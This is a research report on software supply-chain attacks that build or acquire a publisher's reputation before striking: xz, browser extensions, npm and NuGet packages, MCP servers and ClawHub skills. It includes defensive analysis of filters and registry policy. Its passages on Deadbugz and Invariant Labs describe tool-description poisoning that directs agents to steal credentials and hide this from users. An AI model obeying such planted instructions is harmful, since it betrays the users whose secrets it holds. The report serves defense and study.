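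Nealon considers this a usable first filter, since it reduces nearly 2,000 people to four. Three of the four were false alarms, about 0.15% of the honest contributors. Among 100,000 contributors, the same rate would give 150 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one. Nealon also chose the limits knowing which account the search had to find. A new attacker could wait 25 months before approving their own changes, or use a second fake account to review them.

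Contributors A and B gained this kind of control faster than Jia Tan did. A personal meeting and a shared employer cleared A and C, and a count of contributions includes neither. So the search may be most useful for deciding whose connections to check before a project gives a newcomer the right to publish releases.

Such records may also be getting easier to build. Przymus and Durieux classified every line that Jia Tan had changed and found that most of the work was documentation and translation, not program code. Jia Tan replaced the project's translation process, apparently using automatic translation or text copied from other projects, since one person was unlikely to know so many languages. Jia Tan also used a grammar checker and software warnings to find small things to fix. This work kept the account active without inviting the close review that core code gets.

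Przymus and Durieux expect language models to automate more of this work at a lower cost, though they do not describe an AI persona that did what Jia Tan did. If they are right, an attacker could maintain a plausible record in dozens of projects at once and attack through whichever one first gave it control. Jia Tan's relationship with Collin may be harder to automate, since the two worked together privately for months before Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. That difficulty would do little to protect a project that grants publishing rights for translations and typing corrections.

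### ShadyPanda

Koi gave the name ShadyPanda to the operator or operators behind a series of harmful browser extensions, and described a seven-year campaign that infected 4.3 million users. Most of those users had extensions for which Koi documents no long clean period, so the two figures together don't show that years of waiting led to 4.3 million infections.

| Extensions | Harm | Installations | Documented wait |
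|---|---|---|---|
| 145 wallpaper and productivity extensions, 2023 | Added hidden sales commissions and tracked users | Not given | None, though some lasted months before detection |
| Infinity V+ and others, early 2024 | Redirected searches and copied cookies | Not given | None; stores removed them within weeks or months |
| Clean Master and four others | Ran any code the operator sent, from mid-2024 | About 300,000 | About five years for three of them |
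| WeTab and four other Edge extensions, launched around 2023 | Recorded browsing, searches and clicks | About 4 million | None given |

The long wait therefore applies to only part of the group with about 7% of the installations. Koi reports that three of the group's five extensions went online in 2018 or 2019, but also that all five worked honestly "for years". The Hacker News says this only of those three. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* says all five had operated normally since 2018. Clean Master, with more than 200,000 installations, is the best example of a long wait.

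Clean Master also had the best reputation signals of any case here. Google had featured and verified it, and it had many users, although The Hacker News notes that nobody knows whether the operator inflated the download figures.

In mid-2024, the browsers automatically updated all five extensions. Each installed copy then contacted a server every hour, downloaded whatever program the operator had put there, and ran it with full access to the browser. The program that Koi examined sent users' encrypted browsing histories to the operator and switched to harmless behaviour when someone opened the browser's developer tools. The operator needed only one bad update, because it could then change what the extensions did every hour without submitting anything more to the store.

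Koi writes that this lasted more than a year. The stores had removed the five extensions by the time Koi published its findings, but removing an extension from a store does not shut down the servers or clean the browsers that already had the update. After the report, Microsoft told Infosecurity Magazine that it had also removed the extensions identified as malicious on Edge.

The dates don't fit well with Koi's account of why ShadyPanda waited. Koi says the operator learned to play "the long game" after its crude frauds in 2023 and early 2024 kept getting caught, but three of the extensions it used for this were already online by 2019. Koi connects the campaigns through shared servers, code signing and methods of disguising code. These links are good evidence that the same people ran the malicious versions, but much weaker evidence of who ran Clean Master in 2018, or why.

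There are at least three explanations. The operator may have planned the attack from the start, run a real product and later decided that spying paid better, or acquired the extensions from someone else. Users would have seen the same five clean years in each case.

According to Koi, ShadyPanda added hidden installation tracking late in the otherwise clean period to help it distribute the extensions. A reviewer comparing successive versions might therefore have spotted a warning before the full attack.

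### The two-day history of postmark-mcp

postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the publisher's address on every message as a hidden recipient. Koi, which found the change, describes fifteen versions that worked flawlessly, developers recommending the tool to colleagues, and a package that had become part of their daily routine. It warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before turning into malware. Postmark likewise wrote that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions".

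Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 of postmark-mcp to 15 September 2025 and the last release, 1.0.18, to 17 September, so all the clean versions appeared within about two days. The package was gone from npm by 25 September. It was therefore public for ten days at most, which is too short for it to have given months of good service or copied email for months.

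A publisher can release fifteen versions in an afternoon, so an agent that judged the publisher's experience by its number of releases would have been misled.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week. It assumes that about 20% of these were in active use and counts each as one organisation, which gives 300 organisations. Assuming 10 to 50 emails a day from each, it estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily. Only the download count is measured, and Koi is open about guessing the rest.

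Even that number may include few real users. In the download-pumping attack on npm, automated mirrors and scanners downloaded each version about 70 times. At the same rate, 19 versions of postmark-mcp would have collected around 1,330 downloads with no users at all. The rate may have been different for this package, and Koi states that the tool was in hundreds of developers' workflows, so the estimate doesn't rule out harm. But a weekly download count can establish little about a tool in its first week.

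The package had little reputation beyond that of its publisher and Postmark. Koi found that the publisher was a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Snyk counted 31 other packages under his npm account. These might have reassured someone who checked, though neither company established that he published them to prepare for the attack.

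Postmark had its own MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm. The attacker copied that code, added the extra line and used the same name. This makes postmark-mcp mainly an impersonation, with a very short delay before the harmful update. A user could have discovered the problem by checking Postmark's list of official tools. The same check would have found nothing wrong with Clean Master, because its publisher was who it had always appeared to be.

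Koi's software flagged the change in version 1.0.16, and the report came about eight days after the last release. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package without replying. Existing copies would have kept forwarding mail until users removed them.

A second MCP package seems to have followed a similar course. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) mentions that Koi later found one that started as a working command tool and became malicious through an update, which added one backdoor that ran on installation and another that ran during use. Fogel does not say how long the package stayed clean, so we cannot yet count it as a long wait.

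### iRecorder's missing motive

iRecorder was an Android app for recording the phone's screen. Its developer uploaded it to Google Play on 19 September 2021, and ESET (2023) found no malicious code in the early versions. Version 1.3.8, from August 2022, probably introduced the spyware. That makes a clean period of about eleven months.

The altered app contacted a server every 15 minutes for instructions. It could record from the microphone and upload documents, pictures and other files from the phone's download folder. Android did not have to request new permissions from the user, because a screen recorder already needs access to files and the microphone. An updated skill likewise inherits the user's original approval.

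By March 2023, iRecorder had more than 50,000 installations. Some came after the harmful update in August 2022, so the total is a better measure of the app's reach than of its reputation at the time of the update. The developer had other apps on Google Play, and ESET found no malicious code in them. Google removed iRecorder after ESET reported it, and ESET published its findings in May 2023, nine months after the update.

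This looks like a patient attack, but ESET does not call it one. It considers two explanations, that the developer planned to collect users before attacking them or that some malicious actor introduced the change, and has no evidence for either. According to ESET's list of servers, an address later used by the spyware was first seen on 5 October 2021, about two weeks after the app's release. That might point to early planning, but an internet address can have several uses and users over time, and ESET draws no conclusion from the date. The company found the spyware in no other app and calls this kind of delay rare.

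### Delays built into the code

An attacker can also publish malicious code on the first day and set it to activate later. In November 2025, the security company Socket reported nine such packages on NuGet, a registry for software written for Microsoft's .NET platform. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) traces them to an account called shanhai666, which published them in 2023 and 2024 along with three harmless packages.

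Most of the nine packages work with databases. Each time a program sends a query, the package compares the current date with a date in its code, either 8 August 2027 or 29 November 2028. It does nothing unusual before that date, but afterwards each query has a roughly one-in-five chance of shutting down the whole program. A shop handling 100 queries a minute would crash in about three seconds on average, and its programmers might well look for an ordinary bug first.

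The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, is for controlling industrial machines and could shut down a program from the moment of installation. After a random 30 to 90 minutes, it also made about 80% of certain commands to the machines fail while reporting that nothing was wrong. That delay is long enough to pass a quick test, but it has nothing to do with the publisher's reputation.

These packages had 9,488 downloads between them. Every release contained the harmful code, about 20 lines among thousands that did what the description promised. A scanner could therefore find the code before it acted, and Socket did so 21 months before the first trigger date. But refusing updates doesn't protect existing users, because the version they already have contains the harmful code. Waiting a few days before adopting new releases can help against other attacks, but it wouldn't help here.

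The publisher's intent is clearer in the case of the database packages than in any other delayed case. The code contains the 2027 date for the harm, so intent doesn't have to be inferred from later events.

An attacker can also delay an attack until a tool has been used a certain number of times. Fogel, who works for Pillar Security, describes an MCP server called "productivity-suite", which formatted and summarised text. The server counted each client's tool calls. After the third, it changed the tool descriptions it sent to the agent to include instructions to look for passwords, access keys and records of past commands, and to hide this from the user. Fogel named the campaign Deadbugz.

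Because the count was separate for each client, a reviewer connecting for the first time would see an honest server even while it was attacking other clients. Three honest calls are enough to pass a short inspection but too few to count as a track record. The technique is similar to one that the security company Invariant Labs had demonstrated in April 2025, in which a harmless tool later changed its description to make an agent send out the user's WhatsApp messages.

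The publisher of productivity-suite showed little patience elsewhere. On 10 August 2026, the account zellkernel sent 23 proposed changes to other people's projects in 74 minutes, most of them adding the server to a project's settings. Of the account's 50 public repositories, 21 dated from that day. When Fogel published two days later, none of the 23 changes had been merged through GitHub, and four were still open. The dates on the account were good reason for suspicion, but an agent that saw only the number of repositories would have missed them.

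### GlassWorm's sleepers

GlassWorm is malware that steals programmers' passwords and cryptocurrency. It spreads partly through Open VSX, a registry of extensions for VS Code and similar editors. In April 2026, Socket identified 73 extensions there that copied the icons and descriptions of popular ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports that six had already received updates that delivered malware. The other 67 looked harmless but were probably meant to receive similar updates later.

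All 73 had appeared at the start of that month, so the attackers had waited only weeks. Some of the updates contained no malware but added a line to the extension's settings that made the editor install a second extension that did. Others downloaded the harmful extension from GitHub and installed it in every compatible editor on the machine.

These sleepers relied on the reputation of the extensions they imitated instead of building their own. SecurityWeek's *Dozens of Open VSX Extension Clones Linked to GlassWorm Malware* reports that the publishers were newly created GitHub accounts with one or two repositories, so even a crude check of account age would have flagged them. SC Media's *GlassWorm attackers activate new ‘sleeper’ extensions on Open VSX* reports that both the active extensions and the suspected sleepers were gone from Open VSX by the Monday after Socket's Saturday report.

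Socket stopped most of these attacks before they happened because the attacker made 73 similar copies and activated six first, which exposed the rest. A single well-made extension with its own name, on a two-year-old account, would have had no similar copies to expose it. The other 67 never did anything harmful, so the claim that they were going to rests on their resemblance to the six.

### What the cases can and cannot support

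The table orders the cases by how long the software was clean before the known or planned attack. For ShadyPanda, it uses the clean period of the older extensions.

| Case | Clean period | Signals at the strike | How the harm arrived | Time to discovery | Found by | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadyPanda's delayed group | About 5 years for three of five | Featured and Verified marks, many users | Automatic update | More than a year | Koi | About 300,000 installations |
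| NuGet database packages | None in the code; harm set for 2027 and 2028 | Working software, three harmless packages | Date trigger | 21 months before the first trigger | Socket | 9,488 downloads, including Sharp7Extend |
| xz Utils | About 27 months | Maintainer status, valid signature | New release | 33 days | Andres Freund | Test versions of Debian and Fedora |
| iRecorder | About 11 months | A clean record on Google Play | App update | Up to 9 months | ESET | Over 50,000 installations by March 2023 |
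| GlassWorm sleepers | Weeks | Copied names, icons and descriptions | Update that fetched another extension | Under a month from publication | Socket | Unknown |
| postmark-mcp | About 2 days | Postmark's name, publisher's 31 other packages | Package update | About 8 days | Koi | 1,500 weekly downloads |
| Deadbugz | 3 tool calls | Almost none | Changed tool descriptions | 2 days after the proposals | Pillar Security | No proposal merged through GitHub |

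Only three of the seven had a clean public history lasting most of a year or longer, and none of those three was an agent tool. The known attacks on MCP users have relied on someone else's name or a short period of good behaviour. That may be because the registries are young. MCP appeared in November 2024, so nobody could have waited five years before attacking its users. Attackers may also not have needed to wait, because a new account can still attract users within days.

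A minimum age of six months would have hindered GlassWorm's new accounts. It would have caught postmark-mcp if the registry had applied it to the package, but perhaps not if it had applied it to the account, whose age is unclear. It would not have affected xz, Clean Master or iRecorder. Age requirements still seem worth having for agent tools, where the documented waits are short, even though cases from the older registries show that some attackers can outlast them. Attackers would presumably respond by waiting longer, though the table cannot show how many would do so.

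In nearly every case, investigators first noticed a problem in the software, such as slow logins, a new recipient or a suspicious date. The publisher's history mattered mainly for GlassWorm, where new accounts and copied listings helped connect the sleepers. Outsiders made the discoveries, though ESET was working with Google as a partner in checking apps. Most of these outsiders were companies that sell detection tools. Koi ends both of its reports by recommending its own monitoring, and years of patient deception make a better case for monitoring than a two-day-old impersonation does. The technical findings can still be right, but the dates should be checked separately.

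These cases don't show how often a publisher with two clean years turns malicious. Estimating that rate would require counting all the publishers with two clean years and finding every attack among them. The published cases include only the attacks that somebody found, so the table is missing any spies who were never caught. Freund caught the xz backdoor partly because it was slow, and a faster version might have reached the stable editions of Debian and Red Hat, where it could have stayed for much longer.

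Attackers who gave up are also hard to detect. Someone may have spent a year correcting documentation for a small library, failed to become its maintainer, and moved on. Their contributions would still be in the project and would look like those of any volunteer who lost interest.

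## Histories that are bought, inherited or stolen

An attacker can skip the wait to build a reputation by taking over a history that somebody else built honestly. A registry lists releases, ratings and badges under an account name, and it accepts updates from anyone who can log in to that account. When the account changes hands, the new holder gets its record and can send updates to the machines that already accept them from that account.

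McConnell (2021), in *Malware in open-source web extensions*, explains why this happens even to open-source software, which in theory belongs to its whole community. Somebody has to collect everyone's changes and publish releases, and Chrome's store effectively gives that job to a single account holder. That person can sell the account even if they wrote only part of the code.

### Open sale

The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by suspending idle tabs, had about two million users. In June 2020 its creator, Dean Oemcke, transferred the GitHub repository and the store listing to a new maintainer. He mentioned a purchase in his announcement but did not identify the buyer.

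That October, the new owner published a release that didn't match the public code and had no list of changes. It downloaded a script from a domain that imitated Open Web Analytics, a tool for counting visitors. Anyone who opened the script's address directly got a harmless copy, so McConnell and the other users who investigated never found out exactly what the real one did. They feared that it collected passwords, because the owner had recently made small changes to justify asking for permission to intercept web requests.

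The owner removed the script a month later. But the October release had apparently switched off automatic updates, so most users kept the harmful version until Google removed the extension on 4 February 2021. By then, a handful of people had known about the harmful version for four months. According to McConnell, each of them complained, switched to a safe copy and moved on, while newer messages buried the warnings.

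Nano Defender, an extension that helped ad blockers avoid detection, had more than 200,000 users when its developer sold it because he could no longer keep up with the work. The buyers began collecting users' data immediately.

A more recent sale suggests that some developers build extensions to sell them. According to The Hacker News (2026), the developer of QuickLens, which searched the screen with Google Lens, listed it for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. A new owner's address appeared in the store on 1 February 2026. On 17 February, an update removed the protections that websites use against outside scripts and made the extension check a server for new code every five minutes. QuickLens had about 7,000 users and had held a Featured badge, according to TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets*.

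ShotBird, a screenshot extension from the same developer, had 800 users and had held a Featured badge since January 2025. It also changed owners in early 2026, then showed users a fake Chrome update that installed malware on Windows. Researchers attribute both attacks to one attacker because of their similarities. None of this shows that the seller knew what the buyer intended. The seller had earned the badges through honest work, and the attacker waited only 16 days before using QuickLens.

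It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, who controlled software at a given time. Malwarebytes' *Barcode Scanner app on Google Play infects 10 million users* (2021) lists the releases of an Android app that became malware in late 2020. The publisher was LavaBird Ltd on 4 December and "The space team" on 7 December. In Malwarebytes' *Who is to blame for the malicious Barcode Scanner*, LavaBird apologises to users and asks Malwarebytes to name The space team as the real developer. Malwarebytes found a saved copy of the store page that showed the new name on 7 December. But its first investigation had found LavaBird listed as the owner before that date, so the transfer alone did not settle who was responsible.

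### A gift to a volunteer

Some owners hand over control without being paid. In 2018 Dominic Tarr had 422 packages on npm, including event-stream, a widely used toolkit for handling flows of data. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) describes how he lost control of it. On 5 August a user called Antonio Macias published a harmless package named flatmap-stream. Another user, right9ctrl, then offered to help Tarr and to add flatmap-stream to event-stream. Tarr gave right9ctrl full publishing rights and ended up with none himself.

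Tarr wrote in a comment that eWeek reprinted, "He wanted to maintain the module, so I gave it to him." He said he earned nothing from the package and hadn't used it for years.

In September right9ctrl released a version of event-stream that depended on flatmap-stream. *The event-stream vulnerability*, published by CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, explains that the copy of flatmap-stream on npm contained code missing from the public files on GitHub. The code targeted Copay, a bitcoin wallet, and could capture the keys that control users' money. Event-stream was downloaded another 8 million times before anyone noticed. npm's security team learned of the attack on 26 November, removed the harmful versions and took over the package, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*.

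Jia Tan needed more than a year of contributions to get similar rights over xz, while the event-stream attacker got them in weeks with an offer of help and one small working package. Tarr's long record as a publisher did not protect users, because he was no longer the one publishing.

### Old accounts and expired names

Criminals also sell accounts directly. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky found Google Play developer accounts on criminal forums for $60 to $200 each. The buyer gets the account's age and any identity checks it has passed, but not necessarily any users.

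Such sales are hard for outsiders to trace. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) links a 12-year-old GitHub account that had been dormant for more than five years to a Chrome extension that copied users' ChatGPT conversations. Such an account would be useful to a buyer or a thief, but its original owner may have returned to it.

If the domain in a publisher's email address expires, an attacker can sometimes take over the publisher's account by registering the domain and requesting a password reset, which is sent to that address. An attacker did this in May 2022 to the publisher of ctx, a small Python package on PyPI, and released versions that copied access keys from users' machines. PyPI now checks for expired domains and stops treating email addresses on them as verified.

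Attackers can also take over abandoned repository names. When a GitHub user changes their username, GitHub redirects requests for the old address to the new one. If somebody else registers the old username and creates a repository with the same name, the redirect stops and the old address leads to their code. GitHub blocks the reuse only of names that were popular shortly before the change. An old address can stay in an agent's settings for years without anyone noticing, because the redirect keeps it working.

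### Stolen logins

Breaking into an account is the fastest route, and it can reach the most machines. On 8 September 2025 the developer Josh Junon received an email posing as npm support that asked him to renew his two-factor login. He entered his details on a copy of npm's website. The attacker then published harmful versions of 18 packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads, including chalk and debug. The added code watched for cryptocurrency payments in the browser and replaced the recipient's address with the attacker's.

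| Case | How control passed | Delay before the strike | Reach | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Suspender | Sale, June 2020 | About 4 months | About 2 million users | About 4 months |
| QuickLens | Sale, listed owner changed February 2026 | 16 days | About 7,000 users | Weeks |
| Barcode Scanner | Transfer, December 2020 | Unclear | 10 million users | Some time after 5 January 2021 |
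| event-stream | Gift, 2018 | Weeks | 8 million downloads | More than 2 months |
| chalk, debug and others | Stolen login, September 2025 | Same day | Over 2 billion weekly downloads | Hours |

The theft ended within hours, partly because Junon was still there to notice and respond. A buyer has more time than a thief, because the former owner has left and may no longer follow the project. After a sale or a gift, strangers have to discover the harm, which took months in the two slowest cases here.

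### What a history costs

John Tuckner, who founded the browser security company Secure Annex, tested how cheaply an attacker could buy access to an extension's users. CyberScoop's *Browser extension sales, updates pose hidden threat to enterprises* reports that he bought an extension called Website Blocker for $50, plus a $5 transfer fee. He submitted an update, and his code reached users hours later. The code only redirected one address to a Rick Astley video, but Tuckner pointed out that he could have used the same permission, which users had already granted, to redirect a company's login page to a fake one.

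Extensions with more users cost more. In *I Sold a Chrome Extension but it was a bad decision*, a developer describes accepting a four-figure offer for an extension that had taken an hour to make. It had more than 30,000 users when the developer last checked. If it had about that many when it was sold, the buyer paid between 3 and 33 cents per user.

Velichkov (2024), in *Online companies buying extensions?*, mentions an offer of about $12,000 for an extension and doubts that anyone would risk so much on something Google might block. Another developer replied that most buyers want to hide advertising in the extension and treat the price as a business expense. A third noticed that the bidders' websites were only a few months old.

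Such prices can make sense for an attacker who would otherwise have to wait. The earlier plan, to maintain a tool for 1.2 years at $5,000 a year and then take $45,000, was worth about $20,300 at the start. An attacker who buys a tool that is ready to exploit can take the $45,000 at once, so buying is better at any price below about $24,700, roughly four times what the upkeep would have cost. At $12,000, the attacker would clear $33,000.

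A minimum age for publishers makes this market more attractive. Under the four-year rule in the same example, waiting is worth only $3,100, but a tool already four years old offers a gain of $86,500. The attacker could pay anything less than $83,400 for it and still do better than by waiting. So the rule deters attackers who start with no history, but it raises the price owners of old tools can ask.

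### Why bad buyers want good names

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models the sale of reputations in ordinary business. In the model, a firm's only asset is its name, which summarises its reputation. Customers cannot see when a firm changes hands, so they go on trusting the name, which makes it worth buying. Tadelis shows that there is always an active market for names under these conditions, and that no equilibrium exists in which only good types buy good names.

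A high price for a good name doesn't reliably keep bad buyers out, and an invented example partly shows why. Customers pay $100 in advance to a firm with a good name and $60 to an unknown one. Because they pay before they see the work, the good name is worth an extra $40 to any buyer in the first year. A competent buyer can keep the name good and benefit for longer, but could also have earned a good name without buying one. An incompetent buyer could not have earned one, so a ready-made name is especially useful to them.

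*Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) finds that firms' names rise in price after a success and fall after a failure, but that better firms still cannot set themselves apart by buying better names.

Filipovich (2000) tested whether trade in names has a compensating benefit, since an owner about to retire has little reason to stay honest unless a clean name will fetch a good price. In several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse.

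Free software makes the problem harder, because an honest buyer may expect no income from it. Suppose a free tool has 30,000 users and earns nothing. An honest buyer might offer a token sum, while an attacker who expects to make 50 cents per user could offer up to $15,000. If the tool earned $20,000 a year and honest buyers valued it at ten years' income, they would pay $200,000 and outbid the attacker. On this reasoning, attackers are most likely to acquire the histories of tools with many users and no revenue. The owners of such tools also have the least reason to keep them, as Tarr's explanation shows.

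### Agent tools that change hands

None of the takeovers above involved an MCP server or a skill, but both can change hands in the same ways. Li and colleagues note that users typically install MCP servers straight from source repositories. OpenAI's former store for ChatGPT plugins put every plugin through automated and human review before publication, but MCP servers have no such central check. The major marketplaces for skills don't require a security review either. When a repository changes owners, its address and the command an agent uses to fetch the tool can both stay the same. A skill's new owner also inherits the user's approval.

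ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent identities, makes identities particularly easy to sell. Xiong and colleagues explain that each identity is a token that its owner can transfer to another wallet. Ratings refer to the identity's number, so a buyer presumably gets them along with the token. The transfer clears the address where customers send payments, but no similar rule applies to the ratings.

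These transfers are at least public. An agent could look up when an identity last changed wallets and ignore earlier ratings. Users of Chrome's store have no comparable way to do this. But an agent should not treat every transfer as suspicious. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform that registers agents in bulk, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses, apparently as a routine way of distributing them.

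Hardly anyone needs to buy an ERC-8004 reputation now, because fake ratings cost a few cents or less. If the standard's designers made ratings harder to fake, identities with genuine ratings would resell for more.

### Telling users about a new owner

The simplest remedy is to announce the change of ownership. Tuckner considers it "absolutely impossible" for users of browser extensions to know when ownership changes. An extension called Under New Management tries to detect these changes by checking the developer details of the user's other extensions. Such a check might have caught QuickLens, whose listed owner changed 16 days before the attack.

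LayerX, a security company, found that several malicious extensions had a new listed owner shortly before the harmful update. A change of owner is therefore a reasonable time to look more closely at an extension. LayerX's findings can't be used to estimate how often a sale leads to an attack, because the company started from extensions that had turned malicious, and nobody has a comparable count of harmless sales.

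Customers may also have good reason to ignore the notice. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) model a market in which some owners must retire and customers can see every change of ownership. In equilibrium, customers believe that the new owner of a good firm is good too, and reputation remains tradeable. This works because loyal customers are worth more to an owner who keeps them than to one who exploits them, so honest buyers outbid dishonest ones. But an attacker may value a free extension's users more than any honest buyer does. People who have learned from ordinary businesses to trust new owners could therefore be too trusting when an extension changes hands.

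An agent that updates its tools automatically may never see a notice that a tool has changed owners. In a forum discussion of browser extensions, woodruffw proposed that a disclosed change of owner should stop automatic updates until the user approves them, and that users should be able to report an undisclosed change as malicious. For agents, the registry would have to signal the change in a way the installing program can act on, such as by refusing to deliver the next version without fresh consent.

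### Resetting the record and reviewing again

A registry could also remove the badge, ratings and account age when a tool changes hands. This makes the tool less attractive to new users but doesn't protect existing ones, who will receive the next update anyway. Even if The Great Suspender had lost all its ratings when it was sold, its buyer could still have sent an update to two million browsers.

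Pausing updates protects those users better. If the attacker in the earlier example expects $45,000 from the whole installed base, but only a tenth of users approve the new owner, the gain falls to $4,500 and a $12,000 purchase would lose money.

This would also hurt honest successors. If a maintainer took over a neglected library to fix a security hole, most users wouldn't receive the fix. The registry could reduce this harm by resetting only the facts that describe the publisher and keeping the tool's own history visible, with the date of the transfer marked, since a change of owner doesn't make the existing code any worse.

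Fresh review can also fail because the reviewed files may not contain the attack. The Great Suspender fetched its script from elsewhere. McConnell expected Manifest V3, Google's newer rules for extensions, to make this easier to catch by banning code from remote servers. But in 2026, QuickLens still received its harmful code from a server, saved it in the browser and ran it through an invisible image. A reviewer reading the extension would have seen only a function that creates images. If reviewers check only the first update after a sale, the buyer can also make that update harmless and attack with the next one.

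### Sales that leave no trace

All these measures work only if the registry learns about the sale. An owner can bypass the official transfer process by selling the password, which leaves the account's name, age and badge unchanged. An ERC-8004 owner can sell the wallet's private key, and the blockchain will record no transfer. A dishonest seller might keep a copy of the key or recover the account later, but a buyer who plans to attack within days may accept that risk.

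If a company owns the account, a buyer can acquire the whole company. The legal name and business number that the registry verified remain correct, and the password passes to the buyer with the company. Owners can sell shares in a private company without public notice, so a registry would have to require publishers to report a change of control and rely on their honesty.

Stricter treatment of declared transfers makes these evasions more tempting. If an extension loses its badge and most of its users when its sale is declared, the buyer will pay less for it, so both sides gain by not declaring the sale. A registry might still notice logins from a new country, a new signing key or a new bank account, but an honest publisher who moves abroad or replaces a laptop would cause some of the same changes.

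Another option is to hold the registered owner responsible for whatever the account publishes until that owner declares a transfer. Sellers with a known identity and something to lose would then have a reason to report the sale. The rule would have little effect on someone who sells an old pseudonymous account for $60.

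## How well publisher history filters out ordinary malware

Attackers who wait, buy an account or steal one can get past a check on the publisher's history, but most malware uploads are disposable. *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (2025) counts over 20,000 malware uploads to npm and nearly 9,000 to PyPI between 2022 and early 2025. A filter that stopped most of these would be worth having even if it never caught a patient attacker.

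### How much malware has no record behind it

The ideal test would compare how old malicious and honest publishers' accounts were on the day of upload. None of the datasets discussed here includes this information, so any estimate has to rely on other facts.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, searched GitHub's advisories about malicious npm packages from April 2023 to September 2026. The search found 1,654 packages with at least three apparently clean versions that were at least 30 days old when the first malicious one appeared. That equals about 8% of the number of malware uploads to npm, which is 20,000. The comparison is rough, because the two counts cover different periods and one counts packages while the other counts uploads. Still, it suggests that a rule requiring three versions and a month of history would have stopped around nine in ten malicious uploads.

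The 1,654 packages also came from only 33 incidents, since a single worm can spread through hundreds of packages. Many of the packages belonged to honest publishers whose accounts had been broken into, so patient attackers were responsible for only some.

Ordinary malware also tends to reach few people. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that a three-month scan of 8,249 new PyPI packages found 219 malicious ones, about 2.7%, that two major databases had missed. They had 39,420 downloads in total, an average of 180 each. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a much lower rate of 0.1%, or about 2.5 malicious packages a day among 91,949 collected over 37 days. The second collection is so large that it probably includes updates to existing packages, which are less often malicious than new ones.

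### The ClawHavoc wave

The malware campaign on ClawHub in early 2026 shows how crude such attacks can be. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts began publishing in bulk. They uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. Most were disguised as tools for tasks such as tracking cryptocurrency or summarising videos, and included instructions to install a helper program that stole passwords. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 of hightower6eu's skills by 2 February and found every one malicious.

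All these skills got past ClawHub's rule that a publisher's GitHub account must be at least a week old. The counts include only successful uploads, so they don't measure how many less patient attackers the rule turned away.

Reports give very different totals for the wave, and the later ones are not always higher.

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | What they searched | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
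| 1 February | Koi | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 341 |
| 5 February | Snyk | 3,984 skills on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 |
| 5 February | Antiy | ClawHub's upload history, including removed skills | 1,184 |
| 16 February | Koi | ClawHub as it grew past 10,700 skills | 824 |
| 20 April | Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 ClawHub skills | 627 |

Koi (2026) raised its count from 341 to 824 as it continued scanning new skills, so those two figures are comparable. Antiy's count of 1,184 is earlier than Koi's 824 but includes skills that ClawHub had already removed, so the lower later figure doesn't show a decline.

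Antiy may also have counted some skills more than once. It attributes 677 malicious packages to hightower6eu and 390 to another account, sakaen736jih. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) reports about half as many skills from each account, 354 and 198. Antiy may have counted two versions of many skills, though it does not say so, or the paper's collection may have missed some.

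Snyk (2026) has the lowest total because it counted only skills its researchers had confirmed by hand. They did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged, according to the technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). Zhao and colleagues also confirmed their cases by hand, but started from 2,473 suspects their program had picked out. Their April collection probably includes archived skills, since OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists hightower6eu's account as deleted by early February.

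The sources agree much more closely that only a few accounts were involved. Antiy traced all 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which published 90% of them. The same two accounts published 88% in Zhao and colleagues' data. There may have been fewer attackers than accounts, because skills from one account, zaycv, downloaded files from the GitHub page of another, aslaep123.

This concentration means a limit on uploads could have done more than the age rule. The next table applies different limits to Antiy's counts for the 12 accounts.

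| Most skills a new account may publish | Malicious packages that get through | Accounts needed to publish all 1,184 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,184 | 12 |
| 20 | 117 | 60 |
| 5 | 44 | 237 |
| 1 | 12 | 1,184 |

A limit of 20 would have stopped 90% of the packages and affected few honest publishers. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers 6,309 skills from 2,392 publishers on ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. Only 19 publishers, under 1%, had more than twenty skills in the sample. At least half of the publishers had just one. A rule that required an earlier clean release would exclude all of these single-skill publishers, and no newcomer could ever meet it. A registry could apply such a rule only to promotion or automatic installation, not to publishing.

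### Detectors that use history

Some detectors combine a package's history with other evidence. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents one for finding packages that imitate the names of popular ones. The detector looks for the package that a new upload may be imitating, then estimates the chance of an attack from 18 facts about the pair, including the similarity of the names, the new package's age and number of versions, whether it has a valid licence and code repository, and how closely its files resemble the other package's.

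In tests on a dataset made up mostly of documented attacks, 98% of the packages the detector flagged were attacks (its precision), and it found 92% of the attacks (its recall). On 2,337 harder cases that security analysts had sorted by hand, its precision was 63% and its recall was 64%.

Li, Ma and colleagues then removed groups of facts and retrained the detector. They also tested each version against forgery by changing the easily faked facts about malicious packages, such as the licence and repository, to make the packages look legitimate.

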